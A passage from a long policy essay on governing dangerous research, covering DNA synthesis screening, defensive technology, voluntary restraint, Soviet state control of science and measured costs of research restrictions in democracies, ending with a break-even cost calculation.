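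Some of these gaps may close. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to influence foreign suppliers that want American customers. The advocacy group ARI (2026) notes that the European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology proposal. A U.S. Senate bill described in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, whoever funds the research.

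The industry has moved a long way towards supporting compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. An older essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *Double-Edged DNA*, favoured voluntary guidelines because regulations are slow to write and hard to change. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, calls for enforceable rules in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* because a supplier that skips screening can win the order. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the signatories consider it one of the most effective and least restrictive measures available.

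Screening can be useful without being complete. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030 and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers are lax. If 80 percent screened and 90 percent of those passed the tests, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 72 percent chance of raising an alarm with the first order. That risk may deter more attackers than screening catches, since Aum Shinrikyo apparently avoided legitimate suppliers for fear of leaving a trail.

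Screening purchases does not stop an attacker who does not need to buy anything unusual. For example, some ways of altering a pathogen do not start with synthetic DNA. Chip controls would also fail if a dangerous AI method worked on ordinary computers.

### Building defences first

Differential technology development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom, who proposed the principle in 2002, argues that it makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order of inventions still matters. For example, a vaccine is much more useful if it is developed before an outbreak than after it.

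Nielsen points out that how destructive a discovery is depends on a society's defenses as well as the laws of nature. Fire does less damage in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade, and a virus does less damage to people who are already immune. A society can therefore make itself less vulnerable without suppressing any knowledge.

Unlike monitoring, defences that work against many threats also don't require anyone to recognize the dangerous idea first. Cleaner indoor air and good masks would slow an airborne virus that no reviewer had foreseen. Vaccines are more specific and take longer. In 2020, 326 days passed between the publication of the coronavirus's genetic sequence and the first authorization of a vaccine tested in a full trial. CEPI, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut this to 100 days. An outbreak that doubled every week would still grow about 20,000-fold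 in that time (2^(100/7)), so the general defences would have to slow its spread until a vaccine was ready.

Private companies are likely to build too few of these defences. Safety is often a public good, so people benefit whether or not they pay, and Nielsen notes that markets supply too little of it. He suggests taxing technologies that harm outsiders, possibly with an "AI danger tax". The rate would be hard to set, because open AI models may also greatly benefit people who do not pay for them, and the worst harms have not happened yet.

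Some discoveries may be impossible to defend against. If someone found an easy way to make nuclear weapons, for example, no equivalent of a vaccine could protect a city. Scher and colleagues consider plans to give defenders early access to powerful AI systems, but favour a halt instead because, they argue, nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably pursue human goals. If they are right, a superintelligence built for defence could itself cause the disaster.

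### Asilomar

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared that a laboratory might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. The following February about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the risk, for instance by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and not to do a few experiments at all. NIH turned their advice into rules for its grantees in 1976 and later relaxed them as experience eased concerns about the risks.

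Asilomar shows that scientists can pause promising work without being monitored. But the organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, and Western biologists debated accidents while the Soviet Union was secretly starting a programme to use the same techniques in weapons.

The field was also small, and most of its members worked in public institutions. Berg wrote in 2008 that it would be too late for this approach once company scientists dominated a field, as they now do in leading AI research. The approach may still suit mirror life, which no company sells because nobody can build it yet.

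### The unilateralist's curse

Voluntary restraint can fail even when everybody means well, for a reason that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can alone take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic member decides whether it happens, and that member is often the one who has misjudged the risk most badly.

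Suppose that 20 groups make the same dangerous discovery and that each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64 percent. With 100 groups, it is more than 99 percent. To bring the risk for 20 groups down to 5 percent, each group would have to cut its error rate from 5 percent to about 0.25 percent.

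A second opinion achieves the same thing more easily. If every group had a 5 percent error rate and published only after another group independently agreed, the chance of a wrong decision would fall to 0.25 percent per group and about 5 percent overall. This would require no surveillance, but the groups would have to find each other while keeping the discovery secret. Researchers with the same training also tend to make the same mistakes, so the second judgment may not be very independent.

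Giving every group a veto would create the opposite problem. If each of the 20 groups had a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a harmless result dangerous, together they would suppress about 64 percent of harmless results. A majority vote makes both errors much less likely, but it works only if every group accepts the outcome. Joliot would not accept the other physicists' decision in 1939, and nothing obliged him to.

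### Paying scientists to do something else

Money can influence people who would not hold back voluntarily. The United States, the European Union and Japan were the main funders of the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow to give former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work. By about 2010 the center had committed more than $800 million to projects involving over 70,000 people, or roughly $11,000 per person.

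Some evidence suggests that such grants worked. In 2005 Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published a survey of 602 Russian scientists, about a fifth of whom said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists who had received Western grants were less willing to. But the survey recorded only intentions, and the scientists who sought Western grants may have been less inclined to work in such countries anyway.

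The grants attracted scientists because Soviet science had collapsed, and many of their salaries had collapsed with it. An AI researcher today can earn far more from a company than a public fund could offer. Funding also has little influence on a believer like the head of Aum's biological programme, or on scientists whose own government wants the weapon. The centre also needed Russia's cooperation, and Russia withdrew in 2015.

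### Vetted access

Some hazardous results are useful to the people who build defences. Under vetted access, journals publish the general finding and a trusted body gives the details only to people with a good reason to have them. The American board that reviewed the H5N1 papers wanted something similar in 2011, but there was no practical way to do it at the time.

In the DNA-screening study of October 2025, the researchers restricted access to their sensitive data and code by depositing them with IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva that works on safeguards for biotechnology. IBBIS checks who applicants are and what they want the material for, and applies stricter conditions to the more hazardous parts. The companies that made the screening software had already received what they needed to repair it. Some AI developers limit access to their models in a similar way.

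This works well for data hazards, such as long lists of sequences, because a paper's summary can leave them out. It does not work for an idea hazard that fits into the summary. Everyone who read about the 2025 study learned that AI could produce designs that the software missed, and a skilled team might use that knowledge to repeat the work.

Vetting can also let in the wrong person. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He was authorized to access the bacteria. Ivins died before trial, and an expert committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the case.

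### Who would want a catastrophe?

If critics of the vulnerable world hypothesis are right about human motives, these measures need to stop fewer attackers. Most terrorists want something that the end of civilization would not give them, such as territory or a change of policy. Governments can negotiate with some of them and deter others. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer and may struggle to recruit capable colleagues. Critics add that terrible attacks already seem possible but hardly ever happen. Either such attacks are harder than they look, would-be attackers are less competent than people fear, or existing safeguards work better than people realize.

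The usual reply is that this reassuring record comes from a time when few people had the means. If one person in a million wanted to carry out an attack, that would be about 8,200 people worldwide. If one in 1,000 of them had the skill, about eight could do it. If a new tool gave the skill to one in ten, 820 could. The critics' argument is strong while skill remains scarce, as it still seems to be in biology, but much weaker for a technology that anyone can use.

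Other critics question whether technology has to continue on its present course. Bostrom's hypothesis applies only if technological development continues, so a society could in principle avoid the danger by giving up a dangerous line of work. Human cloning provides some precedent. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and three decades later nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. But cloning a person offers little profit or military advantage, while a country that gave up advanced AI might fall behind its rivals. A ban would then need enforcement, which could again mean monitoring researchers.

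Nielsen complains that many technology enthusiasts assume, without arguing for it, that the world is friendly. He long believed that society should pursue science aggressively and restrict only its obviously harmful uses, but he now doubts that this approach can work forever. He is extremely hesitant about the surveillance Bostrom describes and suspects that there are other solutions.

### When the alternatives fail together

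Critics also warn that a powerful surveillance system would become a single point of failure. People who trusted it might neglect vaccines, DNA screening and emergency plans, and one missed attack would do much more damage. Several imperfect barriers can be as good as one excellent one. If four barriers each stop 70 percent of attacks and fail independently, together they stop more than 99 percent (1 − 0.3⁴). For most known biological threats, improving such barriers looks more promising than searching private messages, so the fourth premise is probably false for those threats.

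The calculation no longer holds if one discovery gets past all the barriers at once. Such a discovery would require only things that people already own, so there would be no purchase to control. It would cause harm that no defence could prevent or contain. People who ignore scientific norms and need no grant or job would be able to find it, and it would be short enough to spread without any restricted data.

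Easy nukes meet all of these conditions by design. A way to build an uncontrollable superintelligence on a home computer would meet them too, but no known technology does. The fourth premise is true in the narrow case where a technology meets them all. Monitoring only virology laboratories and AI companies would not be enough then, because the discoverer might work for neither.

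## Science under state control in the Soviet Union

The fifth premise of the case for monitoring is that the harm it prevents outweighs the damage it does to science and freedom. Monitoring makes sense only if this is true, even where nothing milder would work. The longest record of such damage comes from the Soviet Union, where the state closely supervised research for about six decades. Soviet officials looked for disloyalty, foreign influence and errors of doctrine, and seldom for discoveries that might kill millions. But they approved publications, vetted staff, limited contacts and closed whole lines of work, as governments would have to do to enforce a serious ban on dangerous research.

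### How the state supervised research

In the 1920s the Communist Party paid scientists and mostly did not interfere with their work. Holloway's *Science, Technology, and Modernity* (2017) describes how the Party then took control of the Academy of Sciences, the country's leading scientific body, and had philosophers search scientific work for ideological errors.

Appointments to important posts needed Party approval. Between 1928 and 1932 the government also forced several elections to the Academy to dilute its old membership. *President of Stalin's Academy* (Kojevnikov 1996), a study of the physicist Sergei Vavilov, finds that these elections led to open fights over Communist candidates in the social sciences. In physics, the results mostly reflected the existing balance of power between institutes. When Vavilov took charge of research at an optical institute in Leningrad in 1932, the ministry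 appointed a Communist functionary as director above him.

The censorship office, Glavlit, checked nearly everything before it was printed. Its censors worked from a long, secret list of forbidden subjects. Scientists also needed a certificate from their own institute stating that a manuscript revealed no secrets. Inside many institutes, a security department, usually called the "first department", guarded classified papers, decided who could read them and monitored contacts with foreigners.

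From the mid-1930s to the mid-1950s, scientists could rarely travel abroad. They followed foreign research through journals, though censors locked some publications away in restricted collections. In 1947 the Party made an example of Nina Kliueva and Grigory Roskin, who had been studying a possible cancer treatment and had tried to publish their book in the United States. Officials treated this as trading state secrets and set up a "court of honour" to shame them. Vavilov, by then president of the Academy, said in a speech that it was unpatriotic to give a possible enemy any valuable scientific information.

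Some scientists worked as prisoners. Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki* describes a group of specialists awaiting sentence in Moscow's Lubyanka prison in late 1937, the peak year of Stalin's terror. The police later gathered many such people in prison laboratories called sharashki. Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber in one of them, with help from Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme. The state could evidently force good work out of people who already had the skills, but it could also waste those skills. The economist Nikolai Kondratiev continued his research for several years in a camp, according to VoxEU, before the authorities executed him in 1938.

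### The ban on genetics

Soviet genetics was among the best in the world in the 1920s. Nikolai Vavilov, Sergei Vavilov's elder brother, led the field and collected seeds in about 50 countries, hoping to breed crops that would end hunger. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) traces how the agronomist Trofim Lysenko pushed him aside.

Lysenko promoted vernalization, which means chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers can sow them in spring. He promised much higher yields and believed, wrongly, that the plants would pass the change on to their offspring. Experts thought the technique was promising and advised testing it thoroughly. But the government had thrown farming into crisis by forcing peasants into collective farms, and in 1931 it ordered the technique's immediate use. Lysenko also offered new crop varieties in two or three years, compared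 with the four or five that geneticists offered. By 1935 vernalization had turned out to be laborious and sometimes harmful, and Lysenko blamed enemies for these problems.

Between 1936 and 1938, the authorities shot 12 of the 52 members of the national agricultural academy. Lysenko became its president in 1938. Police arrested Nikolai Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. At the plant institute he had led, at least ten leading researchers were executed or died in prison, 12 more spent years in prison or exile, and over 26 lost their jobs.

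Geneticists continued to teach their subject and criticize Lysenko until 1948. In October 1947, after another famine, Lysenko asked Stalin for help against them and reported on a new kind of wheat. Stalin promised support and later edited the speech that Lysenko gave to the agricultural academy in August 1948. Eight of the 56 other speakers defended genetics. On the last day, Lysenko announced that the Party's Central Committee had approved his report, and three of the eight recanted at once. That autumn, officials dismissed 127 university teachers, including 66 professors. Thousands of people eventually lost their jobs or their rank, and officials had textbooks and laboratory strains destroyed.

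In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear programme, signed a letter against Lysenko. He lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but kept his influence with Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor. From 1956 physicists gave geneticists laboratories in their own institutes, and genetics returned to the curriculum after Khrushchev fell in 1964. By then biologists elsewhere had worked out the structure of DNA and much of the genetic code. Recovery was slow because Lysenko's followers kept many of their posts, and the man who had chaired the 1948 session ran the agricultural academy until 1978. Gordin, in *Lysenko unemployed*, rejects the usual "rise and fall" story of the affair.

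Kojevnikov argues in *Games of Stalinist Democracy* (2000) that the fate of genetics was not typical. The Party boasted of five great ideological successes in scholarship between 1947 and 1951, but only the one in biology led to a ban on an internationally accepted science. The opposite happened in linguistics, where a revolutionary, anti-Western doctrine was dominant until Stalin intervened in 1950 on the side of traditional scholarship. Kojevnikov thinks these disputes followed the rules of Party meetings, in which members criticized a local boss while a higher official served as referee, and that the result depended on how the participants acted. Evidence did not settle the dispute in either biology or linguistics. Borinskaya and colleagues consider Lysenko's victory certain from the start. Stalin's promise of October 1947 supports them on biology, but linguists could not have known in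 advance which side he would take.

### Did the bomb save physics?

Within months of Lysenko's triumph, the minister of higher education and Sergei Vavilov proposed a national conference on physics. The organizing committee held 41 long sessions. University physicists, who resented the Academy's privileges, used the sessions to accuse prominent academicians, most of them Jewish, of philosophical idealism and of grovelling to the West. About 600 people were due to meet on 21 March 1949, but the conference never took place.

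The popular explanation is that Igor Kurchatov, scientific head of the atomic bomb project, warned the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria that the bomb depended on quantum mechanics and relativity. Borinskaya and colleagues also credit the military importance of nuclear research. A version that Kowalski posted to an online mailing list is based on something Kurchatov's deputy said in conversation.

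Kojevnikov found no document to support the story and gives two reasons to doubt it. Kurchatov had not yet tested a bomb, and no official could admit, even in private, that correct philosophy might harm correct physics. The surviving records show only that the Central Committee's secretaries postponed the meeting on 9 April without setting a new date. Kojevnikov suspects a quiet manoeuvre by Vavilov, whose signature is missing from the last request to hold the meeting, but this is also a guess from circumstantial evidence. Holloway finds the bomb story plausible though undocumented, and notes that nuclear scientists complained to Beria in 1952 about an article attacking quantum mechanics.

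The atomic bomb project probably gave physicists some protection, since the committee's critics left those working on it alone. But it is an overstatement to say the project saved physics from the fate of genetics, because the draft resolution condemned individuals and would have changed who held power in the field without banning any theory.

### Cybernetics and mathematics

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, founded by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. In the early 1950s Soviet writers attacked it as a "bourgeois pseudoscience", partly because propaganda officials wanted more anti-American material. Soviet engineers nevertheless kept building computers for the military. One of them, Anatoly Kitov, read Wiener's book in a restricted library and began to promote the subject. Mathematicians from the atomic project helped make cybernetics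 respectable in the mid-1950s, and it soon became so fashionable that researchers used the name as cover for other work, including genetics. But the Party rejected plans by Kitov and others for nationwide computer networks, and in 1969 Leonid Brezhnev told the Central Committee that problems of administration were political before they were technical.

Mathematicians needed little equipment, and few ideological inspectors could follow their work. They were still subject to terror, but nobody imposed a Party line on their theorems. Mathematical work with political implications met more resistance. In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich published a method for making the best use of limited resources, now called linear programming. It was clearly useful for a planned economy, but Soviet economists neglected it for nearly two decades because its implications were hard to reconcile with Marxist ideas about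 value. Americans developed similar methods independently in the 1940s, and Kantorovich shared a Nobel prize for his work in 1975.

### Two measurements

The collapse of communism let economists compare the same countries with and without state control. *Book Translations as Idea Flows* (Abramitzky and Sin, 2014) uses data on 800,000 translations and a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the countries studied to remove worldwide publishing trends. Translations from Western into Communist languages rose fourfold after the collapse and quickly approached Western levels. This implies that Communist countries had been translating only about a quarter as many Western books as they otherwise would have. The catch-up was strongest in the applied and social sciences, and less complete in most former Soviet republics than in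 the Baltic states and Eastern Europe.

Censorship caused only part of the gap. Markets, subsidies and readers' tastes changed at the same time, and scientists relied more on journals than on translated books. The result is good evidence that communism restricted the flow of ideas, but it does not measure how many discoveries the restrictions prevented.

The second measurement concerns the quality of Soviet mathematics. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the collapse, about 30 percent of them to the United States. NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) summarises a study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet work to those whose research did not. After 1992 the first group became less productive and wrote fewer outstanding papers, and more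 of its members moved to weaker institutions or stopped publishing.

Soviet mathematicians must have been very good to displace established Americans. However, the study does not show how good they would have been without state control, and those who found jobs abroad were probably better than average. The study also found no sign that the newcomers had greatly increased the total output of mathematics. This suggests that jobs and journal space were limited, so the Americans' losses are a poor measure of how much knowledge the world had missed because of Soviet isolation.

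There seems to be no comparable estimate of how terror affected scientific output. The nearest large study, by Gerhard Toews and Pierre-Louis Vézina, is about prosperity. *The Gulags and the intelligentsia* (American Economic Association, 2025) reports their finding that areas around camps that held more educated prisoners are richer today. This shows that educated people were valuable wherever the state put them, but it doesn't show what they would have achieved in freedom.

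### Ideology, terror, secrecy, isolation and poverty

Soyfer (2001) argues that crude intervention by Party leaders wrecked genetics and badly damaged fields from soil science to statistics. Other historians stress how much Soviet scientists achieved. Pyotr Kapitza discovered the superfluidity of helium in 1937, at the height of the terror, and Lev Landau explained it in 1941, two years after leaving prison. Kojevnikov describes scientists and politicians who used each other, and the historian Loren Graham has argued that money matters more to science than freedom does.

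The two readings are easier to reconcile if the causes are kept apart:

| Field | Ideology | Terror | Secrecy and isolation | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Banned from 1948 | Very heavy | Isolated | Went to Lysenko's followers |
| Physics | Attacked but never banned | Heavy in the 1930s | Isolated, with much secret work | Lavish after 1945 |
| Cybernetics | Condemned, then embraced | Little, since it arrived late | Early computers were secret | Military support |
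| Mathematics | Mostly left alone | Some arrests | Isolated | Needed little |

Terror and isolation cannot by themselves explain why physics thrived while genetics nearly stopped, because physicists and geneticists suffered both. The clearest difference is that the state ruled on the truth of genetics and put people who rejected it in charge of genetics institutions. Terror surely harmed physics too, though nobody can measure how much. The police shot Matvei Bronstein, a pioneer of the quantum theory of gravity, when he was 31.

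The bomb and the space programme show that secrecy alone did not prevent success, although keeping bioweapons institutes apart made it hard to share expertise. Poverty was a separate problem. Holloway mentions a shortage of computers in the last Soviet years, and after 1991 scientists gained freedom just as their funding collapsed, and many left. Graham is therefore right that freedom without money is not enough, but this does not mean that control is harmless when money is plentiful. A larger budget would not have helped geneticists recover if Lysenko had still controlled the money.

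### What carries over to catastrophic risk

A programme aimed only at catastrophic risk would not need the worst Soviet methods, such as prison camps. It could forbid an experiment without telling biologists what to believe about heredity. Soviet physics suggests that a well-funded field can stay productive under vetting and secrecy if the state leaves its theories alone. Defenders of narrow monitoring can fairly say that Lysenko's case is a poor guide to what they propose.

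Other Soviet problems came from the power to stop research, whatever its purpose. For example, scientists used that power against each other. Lysenko reported his critics to Stalin, and university physicists turned a conference on teaching into an attack on the Academy. A body that could halt projects as threats to humanity would attract similar complaints from scientists about their competitors, and these would be hard to rebut, especially if the evidence were secret.

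A monitoring body's mistakes would also be harder to correct than Lysenko's were. Anyone could test his claims by weighing a harvest, but he kept his influence for three decades because criticism was dangerous. When a monitoring body stops an experiment, it never learns whether the result would have been catastrophic. It would need critics who could challenge it without losing their careers, and some of them would need access to the information it keeps secret.

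Bans also led scientists to relabel their work. The breeder Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetics to produce a high-yield wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but he told the 1948 session that he had followed Lysenko's approach. Scientists who relabel harmless work to protect it make dangerous work harder to find. Kojevnikov (1999) notes that societies differ in how they separate scientific topics from political ones. A monitoring body would have to draw a similar line between ordinary and dangerous research, and researchers would have reason to describe their projects as ordinary.

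State control can increase the danger it is supposed to reduce. Holloway lists limits on public discussion of nuclear safety among the things that held Soviet science back. In 1983 engineers testing a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods could briefly raise its power. The operators of the same type of reactor at Chernobyl in 1986 did not know of this danger. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods helped set off the explosion. A rule against spreading dangerous knowledge would have to allow warnings like this one, although describing how a system fails may also help someone sabotage it.

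The Soviet state never applied its restrictions on science to its own weapons programmes. It built a hydrogen bomb while suppressing genetics, which might have helped feed people, and it later ran a vast secret biological weapons programme. By supervising scientists, the government learned which of them could be useful for such work and gained the means to assign them to it. Any state that monitors dangerous research will learn much the same about who can do it.

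## What research restrictions have cost open societies

Soviet scientists suffered control, terror and poverty at the same time, so their history is a poor basis for estimating the harm a narrower restriction would do. Democracies have imposed several narrower restrictions, and researchers have measured the damage by comparing affected scientists or firms with similar unaffected ones. Some of these restrictions were not safety measures, but each interfered with research in a way that a monitoring programme might, by hiding results, cutting contacts, adding paperwork, withdrawing money or treating scientists as suspects.

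### Secret patents and a scientific boycott

Between July 1940 and the end of the Second World War, the US patent office ordered about 11,200 applications kept secret, roughly one in 25 of those it received, under a forerunner of the Invention Secrecy Act. Officials tended to pick the more important inventions, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) instead uses differences in how long inventions were kept secret. The office lifted nearly all the orders at once at the end of the war, when an invention from 1940 might have been secret for years but one from 1945 for only months.

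Secrecy held back later inventions, at least for firms without government research contracts. Later patents were nearly 15 percent more likely to cite these firms' secret inventions from 1945 than those from 1940, after allowing for differences between years and technologies. Patents that officials reviewed but did not make secret showed no such pattern, so secrecy was probably the cause. Gross found no effect for government contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. This suggests secrecy does less damage when vetted people can still exchange results.

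Firms also moved away from fields where they had received secrecy orders. Gross compared firms' patenting in these fields before and after the war. In 1946–50, the chance that a firm patented in such a field had fallen by about 27 percentage points more if all its wartime applications there were secret than if hardly any were. For small firms, the difference was 67 points. To measure commercial use, he searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from patent titles. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946.

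The policy seems to have kept inventions out of public view. New words from secret patents spread no faster than others through books and other patents until 1945, when their use jumped. However, word use in print doesn't measure what foreign spies had learned. The main weakness in the evidence of harm is that patents measure invention imperfectly, since a firm that stopped patenting may have kept inventing privately. Gross thinks this is unlikely to fully explain the drop in patenting, because large firms would then have reacted more than small ones.

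A scientific boycott did broader damage. When the First World War began, scientists on the two sides lost touch, and afterwards the Allies shut Germany and its partners out of most international conferences until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used entry stamps in Harvard's library to measure how long journals took to arrive. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the war and about 500 days in 1917. The share of citations to recent research from the other side fell by about 85 percent, relative to research from home. Citations to older papers from the other side did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists had not seen the new work, rather than refused to cite it.

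Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on the best research from enemy countries with fields that had relied on the best research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended on Germany much more than American biologists had. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists published 33 percent fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. Losing access to the top 1 percent of research reduced output about twice as much as losing access to the top 3 percent, and output fell most among the most productive scientists.

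The obvious weakness of this evidence is that the world war disrupted science in many other ways. Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they left out chemists, who did the most weapons work, and when they accounted for each country's war deaths. Those checks make general wartime disruption a less likely explanation, but they cannot rule out every difference between the fields. The boycott also cut off whole countries, so the harm it did is a rough upper limit on the harm from banning a few dangerous papers.

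### Pathogen rules and stem cell funding

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by telephone from a company that supplied microbes to laboratories. He faked a laboratory's letterhead, but no law forbade him to have the bacteria. The supplier became suspicious only after he called back to complain about slow delivery. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) describes how this case led Congress to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens and toxins. After the anthrax letters of 2001, new laws required laboratories to register even if they only stored these agents, and required staff to pass background checks. The laws also barred some people from access to the agents, including anyone facing a serious criminal charge.

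*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, using *Klebsiella*, a bacterium the laws didn't cover, as a control. Research on the regulated organisms grew and more newcomers entered the field, but the work became much less productive per dollar. Anthrax papers fell from 17 to three per million dollars of funding, and Ebola papers from 14 to six, according to Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*. Elizabeth Casman, who led the work, told The Scientist (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that the cost of research had risen perhaps fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola.

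The rules cannot account for all of this. The government greatly increased biodefence spending at about the same time, and some of the money presumably paid for buildings and vaccine development that produced few papers. *Klebsiella* was not a biodefence priority, so it is a poor guide to how a sudden surge of money affects a field. The figures are consistent with costly rules, but also with a field that received more money than it could quickly turn into publications.

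Funding limits are milder than licensing. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Because work on those lines still qualified, ITIF (2012), a technology policy think tank, is wrong to call this a ban on federal funding of the research. Scientists could study newer lines if they raised private money and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his work in the field because of this burden.

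In 2001, the United States restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates that American output in the field then fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. The paper used citations to track research that built on the field's early discoveries, and compared its growth with that of other areas of biology that the policy didn't affect. The recovery came mainly from elite American universities and from Americans who worked with foreign partners.

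The estimate depends on how well the other areas predict what stem cell research would have done without the policy. Foreign governments were also investing in the field, so part of the American lag may reflect faster growth abroad. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* sets out the opposite view, that the policy increased total funding by provoking states, companies and philanthropists to contribute. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004. But that money came three years later, and a state is unlikely to do the same for research that the public fears.

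### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter economic espionage. Around the same time, NIH began investigating grantees for undisclosed ties to China. Prosecutors charged around two dozen academics, mostly with hiding Chinese funding or jobs rather than stealing secrets. Several cases failed, including one against the MIT engineer Gang Chen, and the department ended the programme in February 2022.

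*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared American life scientists who had collaborated with researchers in China to those who had collaborated with researchers in other foreign countries. After the NIH investigations began, the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially in fields with a lot of NIH funding and many Chinese collaborations. The main complication is the pandemic, which disrupted travel to China for longer than travel to most other places.

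*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 percent of those who had won federal grants wanted to avoid applying again. The survey had no comparison group, frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, and those who think about leaving may not go. Even so, frightening scientists into moving to China would do little to help a country stay ahead of China in research.

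### Who pays, and for how long

Research restrictions seem to disadvantage small groups and researchers without connections the most. Secrecy orders harm small firms most, and elite universities led the recovery in stem cell research. Large institutions can afford lawyers and spare laboratories, and can find foreign partners. A restriction may therefore concentrate research in fewer groups, which makes the field easier to monitor but removes some of the people who might have tried different approaches.

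Restrictions also harm people whom nobody meant to restrict. The American biochemists, for example, belonged to the side that organized the boycott. Dias and colleagues found that Americans and foreigners wrote fewer papers together on anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, although that work was much less dangerous. None of the studies measures such spillovers fully, because the comparison group usually comes from a neighbouring field. The comparison understates the damage if the restriction also harms that field, and overstates it if scientists move there to escape the restriction and make the field more productive.

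The effects lasted for very different lengths of time:

| Effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Du Pont's catalogues omitted terms from secret patents | Gone by the 1949 edition |
| American stem cell research fell behind | Mostly from 2001 to 2003 |
| Inventors built less on patents with long secrecy | Clearest in patents filed three or four years later, then faded |
| Firms avoided fields where they had received secrecy orders | Still visible in 1956–60, over a decade after the war |
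| Scientists who had relied on enemy research published less | No relative recovery by 1930, four years after the boycott ended |

Information spread fairly quickly once a restriction ended, but firms and scientists took much longer to recover. An invention that was kept secret can go into next year's catalogue, but a firm that has closed a laboratory or retrained its staff may have no reason to resume the research. A government that plans a temporary ban should expect some of the harm to continue after it lifts the ban.

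No study separates the damage caused by research restrictions themselves from the damage caused by uncertainty about them, but the cases suggest that the mix varies. The wartime patent office told each applicant whether an invention was secret, and review without a secrecy order had no measurable effect on later citations. The stem cell rules were expensive but fairly clear. By contrast, about 550 scientists reported fear in one survey, more than 20 times the number of academics charged under the China Initiative, so most of the initiative's harm probably came from people not knowing what might get them into trouble. The vague terms in the July 2026 US policy on high-risk biology could have a similar effect, much as news of surveillance seems to have discouraged lawful reading.

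### A break-even calculation

To compare these costs with the benefits, suppose that a restriction destroys research worth C dollars a year and that the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would cost L dollars. The restriction breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by

Δp = C / L

If a restriction costs $10 billion a year (C) and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion (L), the restriction is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of catastrophe each year by at least Δp = C/L = 10¹⁰/10¹⁴, or 0.01 percentage points. The $10 billion is about what a 35 percent loss would cost in a field whose research is worth $29 billion a year, and the $100 trillion is a little less than a year of world economic output.

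The answer changes in proportion to each input:

| Research lost each year | Catastrophe costs $10 trillion | Catastrophe costs $100 trillion | Catastrophe costs $1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Varying both inputs by a factor of ten in either direction gives a required reduction anywhere from one in a million to one in 100. The studies' rough percentages for lost output help a little in estimating C, but nobody knows how to convert missing papers into dollars. A delayed discovery also costs less than one that never happens.

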